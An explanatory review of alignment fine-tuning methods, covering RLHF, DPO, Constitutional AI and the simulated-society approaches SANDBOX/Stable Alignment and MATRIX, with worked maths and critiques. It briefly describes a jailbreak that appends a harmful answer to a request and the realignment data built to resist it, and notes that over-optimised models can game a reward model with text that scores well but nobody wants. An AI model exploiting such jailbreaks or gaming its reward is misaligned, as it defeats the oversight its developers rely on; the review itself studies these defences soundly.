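# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Interaction Data from Simulated Social Scenes

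## Preference training and the idea of learning from simulated social reactions

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model grammar, facts and many opinions, but does not teach it to answer people consistently well. Developers teach it that by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen data. Some fine-tuning methods get this data from simulated social interactions. Language models play people who answer questions, react to one another's answers, rate them and revise them, and developers then train a model on the record. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, proposed an early version of this approach as an alternative to preference training, in which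 a model learns to favour the answers that raters preferred.

### From examples to preferences

Suppose a user writes that a neighbour's dog barks all night and asks for a note to put through the neighbour's door. A model that has only been pretrained may write more complaints about dogs instead, because a web page that began that way might well continue that way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this mismatch between predicting web text and doing what a user asks, and the remedy they applied to OpenAI's GPT-3.

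The remedy starts with supervised fine-tuning. Somebody writes a good note, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that note a more probable answer to the request. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 requests. A demonstration alone doesn't show what a bad note looks like, and writing a good note takes effort, often more than choosing the better of two.

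Preference training runs on such choices. The model writes two notes. The first mentions the barking, allows that the neighbour may not know about it and suggests a chat; the second announces a call to the council. A rater reads both and picks the first. After many thousands of choices like this, the developers train a reward model on them, usually a copy of the language model altered to put out a single number instead of text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption about how the numbers relate to the choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

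$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two notes, and $r$ is the score. If the friendly note scores one point above the threatening one, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers it. A lead of four points gives 98 per cent. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

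Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes fresh notes, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring notes more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the first has drifted from the second in the answers it tends to give, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on notes of a certain kind. Without it, strong optimization may lead the model to produce odd text, such as a page of grovelling apology, that scores highly but that no rater would have picked. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning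 from human feedback (RLHF).

The method worked well by the standards of its day. Raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the raters were a small group, and the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the preferences carried over to other people. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the groups that had supplied the training data. That is a small drop, but all the groups came from one pool of hired contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to these people's stated preferences, not to "human values" in general. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) add in *AI Alignment*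 that a single reward model may represent a diverse society poorly.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Take the reference model's probability for each possible note, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and the result is the ideal model for the reward $r$. The same equation read backwards recovers the reward from the model, up to a term that depends on the request alone, and that term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one note from that of another. So the developers can train directly on pairs, with $y_w$ for the winning note and $y_l$ for the losing one, by minimising

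$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Set $\beta$ to 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the model in effect gives the friendly note a 50 per cent chance of winning. Once training has doubled the friendly note's probability and halved the other's, the implied chance is 80 per cent. The update pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round; in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments a naive version without that weighting could make the model degenerate. With it, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as RLHF or better.

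*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with being much simpler to implement and more stable to train. However, DPO still learns from a prompt, two responses and a judgment of which response is better.

Preference training is still in use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how a broader set of training techniques developed around RLHF, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

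### Letting a model do the rating

Human raters are slow and expensive, and a language model can do the choosing instead. This is AI feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, worked out the version from which the company Anthropic developed its present training of the Claude models. They began with a model that RLHF had made helpful and nothing else. Imagine that its note about the dog closes by remarking that noisy dogs sometimes eat things they shouldn't. The researchers append an instruction to identify whatever is harmful in the answer, and the model produces a critique: the last line reads as a threat to the animal. A second instruction asks for a rewrite, and the line disappears. The cycle can repeat, each time under a principle drawn at random from a short written list, the constitution. Supervised fine-tuning on the final versions follows. (The real experiments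 used requests that crowdworkers had written to bait the model into harmful answers, which a plea about a barking dog is not.)

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a model then chooses, in a multiple-choice question, which one better fits a given principle. A reward model is trained on these choices for harmlessness and on human choices for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. Bai and colleagues used around ten principles, which they acknowledge picking in a fairly ad hoc way.

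Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. But they were told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and one aim of the new method was to eliminate evasive answers.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes the company's January 2026 constitution as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses, to help train later models. Anthropic therefore already trains on feedback from a model that has read a set of principles. A simulated society has to offer something that neither this feedback nor the judgments of 40 contractors in 2022 could provide.

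### Reactions as training data

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises a long literature showing that human norms develop through interaction, observation, rewards and sanctions. Someone who pushes a curt note through a neighbour's door learns how it went from the neighbour's face the next morning, not from ranked pairs of notes, and writes the next one differently. Liu and colleagues argue that language models train in isolation, without such feedback, and then recite stock refusals. They propose letting models act, receive reactions and revise, then fine-tuning them on these interactions. In SANDBOX, their simulated society, agents draft answers, collect ratings and comments from nearby agents, and rewrite.

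The record of a simulated scene holds more than a preference pair does, including reasons. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) give the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten, and only the last remark helps much with the next sum. In the barking dog example, a preference pair records that the friendly note beat the threatening one, but a comment can add that the threatening one failed because the neighbour works nights and has probably never heard the barking.

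The record also includes several ratings of the same note, which distinguish a six-to-four verdict from a ten-to-none verdict, and successive revisions, which show which change made a poor note passable. Some versions also simulate consequences. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MATRIX, a simulator that plays out what happens to the people around a request before the model gives its final answer. In the dog example, the neighbour might read the note, take offence and complain to the landlord.

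Parts of this approach have precedents. Constitutional AI had already produced critiques and revisions in 2022, though its supervised stage trained only on the final answers, and a developer could also hire five human raters per pair. Simulation adds parties with different interests and an account of what happens after an answer is given. Pang and colleagues argue that this is an advantage over Constitutional AI because a model has trouble applying an abstract rule in context, whereas a simulated scene produces criticism of a specific answer to a specific request. A defender of written principles could reply that the model under Constitutional AI also writes its critique for a specific answer, and that only the principle is general.

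### What a simulated neighbour does not have at stake

The analogy with human learning is looser than the proposal suggests. A real neighbour who dislikes the note may stop taking in the writer's parcels for months. A simulated agent loses nothing when it gets a low rating, and revises its answer because it is instructed to. People in a street remember who wrote the nasty note, while the memory in SANDBOX stores an agent's own past answers, mainly to keep its opinions consistent. Human groups can also fine, shun or expel people, and a rating on a seven-point scale is a weak substitute for these penalties. People have some choice about whom they deal with, and the threat of being dropped keeps many of them polite, whereas agents in SANDBOX have fixed neighbours on a grid.

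The lack of real consequences for the agents seems not to matter for the learner, because training changes the model's weights whether or not any agent suffered, and that update acts as a sanction. It seems to matter more for the judge. A person who has lived beside the writer of the note knows things about how it landed that no one could have predicted from reading it, partly because that person had something at stake. A simulated judge has only the text and whatever its underlying model learned about neighbours in general. Liu and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their simulated society, which communicates only in text and treats social norms as fixed.

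What an agent learns also depends on what its environment rewards. In Brennan and colleagues' mathematical model, copies of an agent choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only the copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20, the population grows fastest when 80 per cent of its members choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. An agent that learns from experience converges on whatever split its environment rewards, so a badly designed or manipulated environment socialises it just as effectively in the wrong direction. The supporting experiments use small neural networks, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that deployed language models work the same way. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that "learning from society" is good in itself, because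 the result depends a good deal on the society.

### Who plays the judges

In a simulated society the judges are language models, and developers have three options for casting them.

The first is a teacher model, separate from the model being trained and usually stronger or already aligned. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI models, including GPT-4, to play the members of the society. They excluded the small LLaMA model they meant to train, because training a model on its own output can degrade it. When a teacher model does the judging, any improvement may come simply from the small model imitating a larger one, and the simulated social setting may contribute little.

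The trained model can instead play every part itself, as in MATRIX. The "monopolylogue" in the paper's title is a stage show in which one performer takes all the roles. With this setup, the model cannot copy a stronger model, but it also gains no new knowledge of what people want. Pang and colleagues do not claim that it does; they say the simulation activates knowledge of social norms that the model already acquired in pretraining. If the model has never learned that people in some places find a note through the door ruder than a knock, its characters are unlikely to mention it.

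The remaining option is a simulator fitted to human data, such as the recorded judgements of a particular community. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar. They expect publicly available models to reflect mainstream opinion and think that underrepresented groups may need models trained on their own data. This option does add new information about people, but the data must be collected and the simulator may fit them poorly. A reward model is already a simple version of such a simulator, since it imitates the choices of a few dozen contractors and outputs one number.

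Surveys of the field can blur these differences. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, sort training methods by where the signal comes from, with separate classes for the model itself, imitation of an aligned model, feedback from other models, and feedback from an environment. They put social interaction under environment, which they contrast with a trained model. This fits a society of people reasonably well. It fits less well when the society's members are language models, and the signal may then belong in one of the other classes.

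The evidence should therefore show what training on simulated social reactions improves over ordinary preference training when both use comparable data and models. It should also show whether the simulated judges add anything to the values already present in the models that play them.

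## How a simulated society of rating and revising agents produces training data

SANDBOX, the simulated society that Liu and colleagues built, is a ten-by-ten grid with one agent in each cell. Each agent is a language model with a memory of the questions it has already answered. The researchers built three versions of the society, each with a different OpenAI model from 2022 or 2023: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or GPT-4. All three models were much stronger than LLaMA 7B, the small model later trained on the resulting data. Another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, served as the observers, which rate answers and have no memory. For topics, the researchers used 9,662 contentious questions from a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had published.

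The agents have no personas. The prompt for a first draft gives the agent a number from 1 to 100, an answer it gave earlier to a similar question, and the new question. It includes no age, job, religion or politics. At first, agent 12 and agent 80 in the GPT-4 society are therefore the same model with different numbers. Any difference between them must come from the questions they happen to get, the reactions they receive and the randomness of text generation.

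### One question, from draft to memory

Liu and colleagues call the interaction procedure Back-Scatter. One of their sample questions asks how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught. Suppose it goes to agent 37. (The steps below are the real ones, but the answers and ratings are invented.)

Before agent 37 writes anything, the program searches the agent's memory for a similar question by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. If the best match is close enough, the program copies the old question and answer into the prompt. Suppose agent 37 once flatly refused to help with shoplifting. With that refusal in the prompt, the model drafts, "No. Stealing is against the law."

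The program now picks the agents that will react. They can be neighbours on the grid or agents further away, and a dropout rate excludes some of them to reflect that people don't consult everyone around them. Each chosen agent rates the draft twice on a scale from 1 to 7 and gives a reason each time. One prompt asks how well the answer fits shared social values, and the other asks how much the agent would love to keep talking to whoever wrote it. Agent 38 gives the draft 5 for alignment, because it refuses to help a thief but offers nothing to someone who may need money, and 2 for engagement, because it is curt. Agent 47 gives it 6 and 2, and comments that the cashier usually gets blamed when money is missing from the till.

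The program combines the feedback and passes it to agent 37, which rewrites the answer using the feedback, the draft and its own memory. In the new version, the agent still declines, but it mentions the cashier and suggests asking the employer for an advance on wages. An observer gives the draft scores of 5 and 2, and the revision 7 and 5. The revision goes into agent 37's memory and will shape its next draft on a similar subject. A separate store keeps the feedback and the observers' scores.

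The agents improve their answers because they follow a rule. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, a preprint of the same work, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) state it as an instruction to make a better impression on others by aligning one's responses better with social values. Memory is supposed to make the improvement last. Without it, they argue, an agent couldn't accumulate experience and the society couldn't move in the direction the rule sets. But memory also lets early answers shape later ones. If an agent's first answer about theft were a sermon, its later drafts on theft would start from that sermon, and only complaints from neighbouring agents would move them away from it.

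Peers' ratings and reasons guide the revision, while the observers' ratings go into the training data. Liu and colleagues explain in the preprint that the observers' ratings determine how strongly training discourages a poor answer. The observers are copies of one model outside the grid, so the hundred agents supply the answers and reasons but not the ratings used in training. A reader could easily mistake the paper's "collective ratings" for ratings from the whole grid, which matters when judging whether a society adds anything to its members' values.

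### When the simulation stops

The simulation runs until the product of the average alignment rating and the average engagement rating stops rising. If alignment were the only target, a society could score well by refusing everything. With the product, average ratings of 6.5 for alignment and 2 for engagement give 13, whereas 6 and 5 give 30. However, the product can also rise while alignment falls. If a society moves from 6 for alignment and 4 for engagement to 5 for both, the product rises from 24 to 25, which counts as an improvement even though the society's own ratings show that its answers have become less aligned.

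Liu and colleagues call the end state Pareto optimality, which normally means that neither quantity can rise unless the other falls. That term is too strong for a rule that checks only whether their product has stopped rising. The highest achievable product would be Pareto optimal, but a product may stop rising just because further rounds of revision no longer change much.

Liu and colleagues also compared societies made of different models. Larger models generally ended with better ratings, though going from a 6.8-billion-parameter GPT-3 to a 175-billion-parameter one brought no significant gain. Models already trained for alignment reached higher ratings in fewer interactions. They conclude that size alone doesn't guarantee alignment, which seems fair. The result also suggests that much of a society's performance depends on how well its models behaved at the start.

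### From the record to three datasets

The training method, Stable Alignment, has three stages, each with its own dataset. It trains Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that had already learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples generated with GPT-3. The samples follow Alpaca's format.

| Dataset | What the model is given | What it learns to write | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A question | The best-rated answer, in preference to lower-rated ones | Contrastive loss |
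| Self-critic | A question and an answer, good or bad | Feedback on the answer | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Realignment | A question followed by a bad answer | Feedback on the bad answer, then a good answer | Contrastive loss |

The imitation data groups answers to the same question. In the main experiments, each group has one top-rated answer and three worse ones. For the cash register question, a group might include the answer about an advance on wages, the curt refusal, and a list of practical tips from an agent that did what the user asked. Each answer is paired with its rating, so the model can learn that the tips were much worse than the refusal.

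The self-critic data trains the model to play the neighbour. It reads the question and the curt refusal, then has to produce feedback like agent 38's remark about people who are short of money. The data includes feedback on good answers as well as bad ones. Otherwise, the model might learn to find fault with whatever it reads.

The realignment data is meant to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. One kind of jailbreak adds a harmful answer, or the start of one, to the request. The model may carry on in the same vein because pretraining taught it to continue text. A realignment sample contains such a prompt, for example the question about the cash register followed by the list of tips, but the text to be learned is a criticism of the tips and then a proper answer. This trains the model to criticise a bad answer in the prompt instead of continuing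 it. The self-critic stage comes earlier because the model must first be able to write feedback. Liu and colleagues built their adversarial test in the same way, by appending a bad answer to each question, so a high score on it is good evidence that the model learned to handle such prompts and weaker evidence that it resists other kinds of jailbreak.

The size of the data is a little unclear. The main text gives 169,000 samples, or about 17 per question, while the appendix gives roughly 42,000 for version 1.0 of the released data and 93,800 for version 2.0. The two versions don't add up to 169,000, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They show that the data is more varied than Alpaca's training data or ordinary comparison data, measuring variety by the main verbs of the instructions and the objects of those verbs. This captures variety in what users ask for, so a dataset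 could score well by covering theft, gossip and tax evasion and still contain only one moral outlook.

The agents produce the data before training starts, and they can do so in parallel. During training, Stable Alignment needs only the stored record of their interactions, while RLHF needs a reward model in memory alongside the model being trained. Training took about ten hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

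One drawback is that LLaMA never gets feedback on its own answers. RLHF scores the model's own answers, so training can correct a bad habit when it appears. Here, LLaMA learns only from other models' mistakes. If LLaMA tends to invent charities when it tells people where to get help, and the GPT-4 agents don't, the training data will contain no criticism or correction of that habit.

### The contrastive loss

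A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For an answer $i$, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss $J_i$ is small when the model gives the words of that answer a high probability. If only the best answer in a group mattered, one could train on its loss and throw the others away. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that makes use of the others, and they call the result contrastive preference optimisation (CPO):

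$$J_{\mathrm{CPO}} = J_{\mathrm{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \mathrm{best}} \max\left\{J_{\mathrm{best}} - J_i + (r_{\mathrm{best}} - r_i)\,M,\; 0\right\}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating of answer $i$, $M$ is a constant that turns rating points into a margin, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when every lower-rated answer has a higher loss than the highest-rated one, by a margin that grows with the gap in their ratings. Each answer that falls short of its margin adds the shortfall to the penalty.

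Take the three answers about the cash register. The advice about wages has a rating of 7, the curt refusal 5 and the list of tips 2. Say the model's losses on them are 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, and set both $M$ and $\lambda$ to 0.2. (If these losses are averages per token, a token being a word or part of a word, then 1.2 means that the model gives each token of the best answer a probability of about 30 per cent, and 2.0 means about 14 per cent.)

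The refusal is 2 points behind, so its margin is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Its loss exceeds the best answer's by only 0.3, which leaves a shortfall of 0.1. The tips are 5 points behind, so their margin is 1.0. Their loss is 0.8 higher, and the shortfall is 0.2. The penalty is the sum of the two, 0.3, and the total comes to

$$1.2 + 0.2 \times (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.26$$

The model already ranks the three answers in the right order here, but it still incurs a penalty. Most of the penalty comes from the list of tips for thieves, which should be far less probable than a good answer but is only somewhat less probable.

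The weight on each answer's loss shows how strongly training affects that answer. The best answer's loss appears once on its own and once in each active penalty term, so its total weight is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Each of the other two losses has a weight of −0.2, so training makes those answers less likely. The best answer's weight is therefore seven times as large as that of either bad one. This imbalance seems sensible, because Liu and colleagues found that a much larger $\lambda$, or too many low-rated answers in a group, lowered the alignment ratings and made the model's text less natural, as measured by the probability a larger LLaMA gave it. They settled on $\lambda = 0.2$ and three low-rated answers.

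Unlike DPO, CPO takes into account how much higher the winning answer was rated. It also has no reference model, and relies on the supervised term to keep the trained model from drifting. The drawback is that CPO treats the rating scale as evenly spaced. A drop from 7 to 5 counts exactly twice as much as a drop from 7 to 6, and it's far from obvious that gpt-3.5-turbo uses the seven-point scale that way.

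The paper's appendix also includes a short program for the loss, which doesn't quite match the equation because it averages the penalty terms instead of adding them. In the example, the average shortfall is 0.15, so the total would be 1.23. With three low-rated answers in the group, averaging cuts the penalty to a third whenever all the terms are positive, which has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$ to about 0.07.

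The program also applies the floor of zero after averaging, whereas the equation applies it to each answer separately. Suppose the loss on the tips were 3.0, past its margin. Under the equation, the tips would add nothing, the refusal would still add 0.1, and the total would be 1.22. In the program, the tips' surplus of 0.8 would outweigh the refusal's shortfall, so the average would be negative and the penalty would be zero. This may be an error in the write-up that didn't affect the experiments, but anyone repeating the work has to find out which version goes with the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.2.

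### How far the norms come from the society

Liu and colleagues want norms to emerge from discussion among the agents, and contrast this with training on predefined rules. They open the paper with a remark by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that AI agents should discover things as people do, not just contain what people have already discovered.

The rating prompt fits badly with that ambition. The rater has to judge how well an answer is "aligned with shared social values", and the prompt lists three criteria: harmless, unbiased, and honest and helpful. It briefly explains each one. Unbiased, for example, means free of gender, ideological and racial bias, and helpful includes explaining things step by step. The list begins with "for example", so a rater could in principle bring in loyalty, modesty or respect for the old, but a language model given three criteria will probably rate by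 those three. In practice the prompt works like a very short constitution of the kind that Bai and colleagues used, except that every rating uses the same one.

The human annotators who compared the finished models received nearly the same list and were asked to choose the more socially aligned answer. A model that had learned only the list from its hundred agents would probably satisfy them. Their choices can therefore show whether Stable Alignment teaches the list well, but not whether the simulated society developed any norm that wasn't on it.

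The agents also brought values from their earlier training into the simulation. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model samples, and text-davinci-003 by RLHF. So even the agents in the society without RLHF had learned from examples people wrote. The simulation did not include LLaMA 7B, which had no such training. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that small models become much safer when they train on the output of large ones, without becoming equally knowledgeable, and they see their results as consistent with it.

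The paper's introduction criticises stock refusals in which a model announces that it is an AI language model. Yet when the researchers asked their socially trained model for the next step in a bank robbery, its refusal included the words "As an AI language model, my purpose is to assist". Liu and colleagues observe that the model rarely begins an answer with such a phrase, which may well be an improvement. But this sentence also looks inherited from the OpenAI models that played the simulated people, since a hundred real people discussing bank robbery would be very unlikely to arrive at it.

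The three criteria still leave open what to tell somebody who asks about a cash register, including whether to mention the cashier, whether to offer help with money, and how warmly to treat a would-be thief. The peers' reasons address such points case by case, and memory carries the results forward. The engagement prompt defines nothing, so the agents have to rely on whatever their training has led them to treat as good company. People learn many norms this way too. A child is taught to be honest, then learns from other people's reactions when a white lie is all right. When Liu and colleagues generated the data with a single agent, the results were somewhat worse, which suggests that the interaction contributes something.

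The society in SANDBOX is best described as applying norms it was given, which can be useful but is much less than developing its own. Researchers could test for emergent norms by deleting the list from the rating prompt and seeing what the agents reward, or by running the same society twice and seeing whether it settles on different customs. The paper tracks average ratings over time, and a rise in these is consistent with either explanation. Liu and colleagues also note that developers can adapt the society's rule to other requirements, so a developer who wanted bluntness or deference could presumably write that into the prompts and get a society that rewards it.

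One way to bring in norms from outside would be to have people supply the reactions. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment in which human evaluations determine which action an openly available language model is rewarded for in each situation. They would then train the same model in an environment that rewards finishing the task regardless of conduct, and count how many exposures it takes to undo what the model learned from people. SANDBOX has no such second phase, so it offers no evidence on how long socially learned conduct lasts under pressure.

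### Fixed norms, English prompts and mainstream opinion

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that the simulation treats norms as static, so the values in the record may already be out of date when training starts. They suggest giving the agents a search engine. This would keep the agents informed about events, but it may not update their norms if the rating prompt stays the same.

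All the work is in English, and the samples depend on the exact wording of the agents' starting prompts. Liu and colleagues think the method could extend to other languages through multilingual models, but they do not claim that it does.

Their warning that publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgements applies especially to this society, because its hundred agents have no personas and all run on one model. They amount to a hundred samples from much the same body of opinion. Independent objections from eight human neighbours would be fairly strong evidence that something is wrong with an answer, but eight copies of GPT-4 may object because of a single shared bias. Running three societies on three models helps less than it might, since one company trained all three.

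The trained model also sometimes gives rather generic answers, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the limited capacity of LLaMA 7B. Each exchange has only one question and one final answer, and they would like to see multi-turn conversations so that a model could find out why somebody is asking before it refuses. The person who asks about the cash register, for example, might own the shop and want to know how staff get away with it. Cao and colleagues list later work that extended the method to multi-turn conversations between characters in different social roles.

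SANDBOX also doesn't simulate what happens after an answer. Neighbouring agents judge the text, but nobody acts on it. The cashier who would take the blame for the missing money appears in the record only if an agent mentions her.

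## Simulating the people an answer would affect

Pang and colleagues built MATRIX, a simulator for stakeholder simulation. When a request comes in, the model drafts an answer, invents people whom the answer would affect, plays each of them and records what happens when the user follows the draft. One of these people could be the cashier who takes the blame for missing money. The model writes its final answer after the simulation.

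### One request in MATRIX

Pang and colleagues give the example of asking how to steal money from a bank. The unaligned model they start with first answers with four methods: armed robbery, card skimming, online fraud and terrorist attacks.

The same model then follows a prompt to picture the roles in the scenario as real people, each with a name, an age, traits and a status. One of them, the user agent, stands for the person who asked and carries out the first answer. In this scenario, the user agent is a robber with money troubles, and the others, called reactive agents, are a bank employee and a policeman. MATRIX can also create objects, such as a calculator or an apple. An object has a written state that the characters' actions can change, but it never acts by itself.

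Next, the model breaks its first answer into steps for the robber, who begins by watching the bank and looking into its security. Each action goes to the social modulator, which is the same model with different prompts. The modulator checks the action against common sense and the record of the scene so far. For instance, it should reject an attempt to empty the vault if the robber hasn't got into the building. If an action passes, the modulator updates any objects the action affects, writes a critique of the harm it might do, and stores both the action and the critique in its memory. It then works out which characters would notice. The policeman presumably doesn't learn about the surveillance at this point, so the robber can keep it secret.

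Characters react to what they notice. The member of staff tries to talk the robber out of the crime, the robber takes the money and escapes, and the policeman steps up patrols and gathers evidence. A scene ends when nobody has anything more to do, or earlier if the user agent does something that makes no sense in the story. The modulator then summarises its memory, in this case as a paragraph about endangered lives, trauma and lost trust in banks. Finally, the model is prompted with the question, its first answer and this summary to write an updated answer.

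The record of the scene is rather uneven. The critiques of the robber's surveillance and of the staff member's shock are word for word the same, and the warning about the loss of innocent lives follows the policeman's collection of evidence. The robber commits only a robbery, so the scene never shows how card skimming or online fraud would affect anyone. These flaws matter little for a question about robbing banks, because almost any of the critiques supports a refusal, but they could matter for a request that poses a real dilemma.

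The bank employee reacts to the robbery, but the modulator judges the answer. It is prompted to assess whether the incident harms the person who asked the question or conflicts with "societal values", so harm to the employee counts only if the model treats it as such a conflict. The characters therefore determine what happens, but the modulator still judges it by a short written rule, though one much more open than the three criteria in SANDBOX.

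The procedure also suits some first answers better than others. A list of methods breaks down easily into steps that a user agent can carry out, but a refusal doesn't, so a scene probably doesn't show much about how a refusal affects someone who needed help.

### From simulated scenes to a trained model

MATRIX can run every time a user asks something, but it is slow. In a test on ten requests, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 341.63 seconds with the scene and 3.46 seconds without it. Pang and colleagues therefore also use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the requests and revised answers, together with dialogue from the simulations, so that it learns to give the revised kind of answer straight away. The tuned model took 6.05 seconds, slightly longer than the original because its answers were longer.

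This saves a lot of computing because the tuned model no longer plays out a scene before it answers. Instead, it relies on what it learned about the kinds of answers that scenes in the training data tended to produce. That may work just as well when a new request resembles the old ones. But if a request affects somebody unusual, the full simulation might include that person, while the tuned model has to generalise from other cases.

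The main experiments used Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. As "Uncensored" suggests, the base model answered a question about burning a car to destroy evidence with a list that included petrol and a car bomb. The training requests, 6,000 of them helpful and 6,000 harmful, came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. Each scene had at most four roles and 12 interactions, where an interaction is one action that the modulator accepts.

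After training, the 30-billion-parameter model answered the question about the car with warnings about prosecution, air pollution, damaged vegetation and the danger to other people if the fire spread. GPT-4 declined in one sentence. The tuned model's answer is more detailed, but it also suggests seeing a lawyer "if you're concerned about protecting evidence", which is the opposite of the user's concern. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the tuned models won most of their comparisons with rival methods.

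Pang and colleagues think that pretraining leaves a model's knowledge of social norms fragmented and underused, and that playing roles activates it. That seems plausible. A model that can list ways to burn a car can presumably also describe how the smoke affects the people next door, if prompted. The results also improved when a larger model played the scene, as expected if the scene draws on what the model knows. However, the prompts may activate some of this knowledge without the role-playing. In the last prompt, the researchers tell the model that bad consequences will follow if the user acts on its first answer, then ask it to reconsider, which is a strong hint regardless of who was in the scene.

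### A theorem about fixed critiques

Pang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that MATRIX does better than Constitutional AI. The argument is about how effective a critique is, which they define as the chance that the model gives a harmless and helpful answer after using the critique to revise its first answer.

The theorem represents Constitutional AI as one fixed critique that people wrote in advance and that applies to every request. The symbol $\xi$ is the critique's greatest effectiveness on any request.

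The symbol $\lambda$ describes the critiques from a simulated scene. Let $p_i$ be the effectiveness of the $i$-th critique alone, and $P$ the effectiveness of all $n$ critiques together. The proof treats the revisions based on single critiques as independent, and the main assumption then becomes

$$P \le e^{n\lambda}\, p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

A small $\lambda$ means that single critiques are rarely much worse than the whole set. Pang and colleagues also assume that the whole set is at least as effective as any critique in it, and that MATRIX has some chance of success on every request. The theorem states that if

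$$\sqrt{\xi} < 1-\sqrt{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

then MATRIX is at least as likely as the fixed critique to produce a good answer, whatever the request.

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.69, so $\xi$ must be below 0.48, meaning the fixed critique must never work more than 48 per cent of the time. If $\lambda$ is 1, the limit falls to about 4 per cent. Pang and colleagues call the condition fairly easy to satisfy because abstract rules give an unaligned model little guidance.

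That may be true of hard requests, but $\xi$ is an upper bound over all requests, including easy ones. If somebody asks for the capital of France, the first answer is fine, and a reminder to avoid harm will almost certainly leave it fine. One such request pushes $\xi$ close to 1. If $\xi$ is 0.99, $\lambda$ has to be below about 0.000025, which in effect requires single critiques to succeed about 99.997 per cent of the time. The condition therefore can't realistically hold for a model that answers ordinary questions.

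One could rescue the theorem by applying it only to requests on which the fixed critique does badly. But then the assumptions do nearly all the work. Since no single critique is more effective than the whole set, each $p_i$ is at most $P$. Putting that into the main assumption gives $P \le e^{n\lambda}P^n$, and therefore

$$P \ge e^{-\lambda n/(n-1)}$$

With 12 critiques and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, MATRIX succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time on every request. This follows without any reference to Constitutional AI. MATRIX then unsurprisingly beats a method that never succeeds more than 48 per cent of the time.

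So a lot depends on whether $\lambda$ is small. Pang and colleagues report that most of their simulations produced no outlier critiques, but they don't estimate $\lambda$. They also say the whole set works better because single critiques are often one-sided and lose effectiveness, which is hard to reconcile with a small $\lambda$. And the modulator's prompt tells it to answer "No" when an action does no harm, but a critique consisting only of "No" is unlikely to repair a bad answer.

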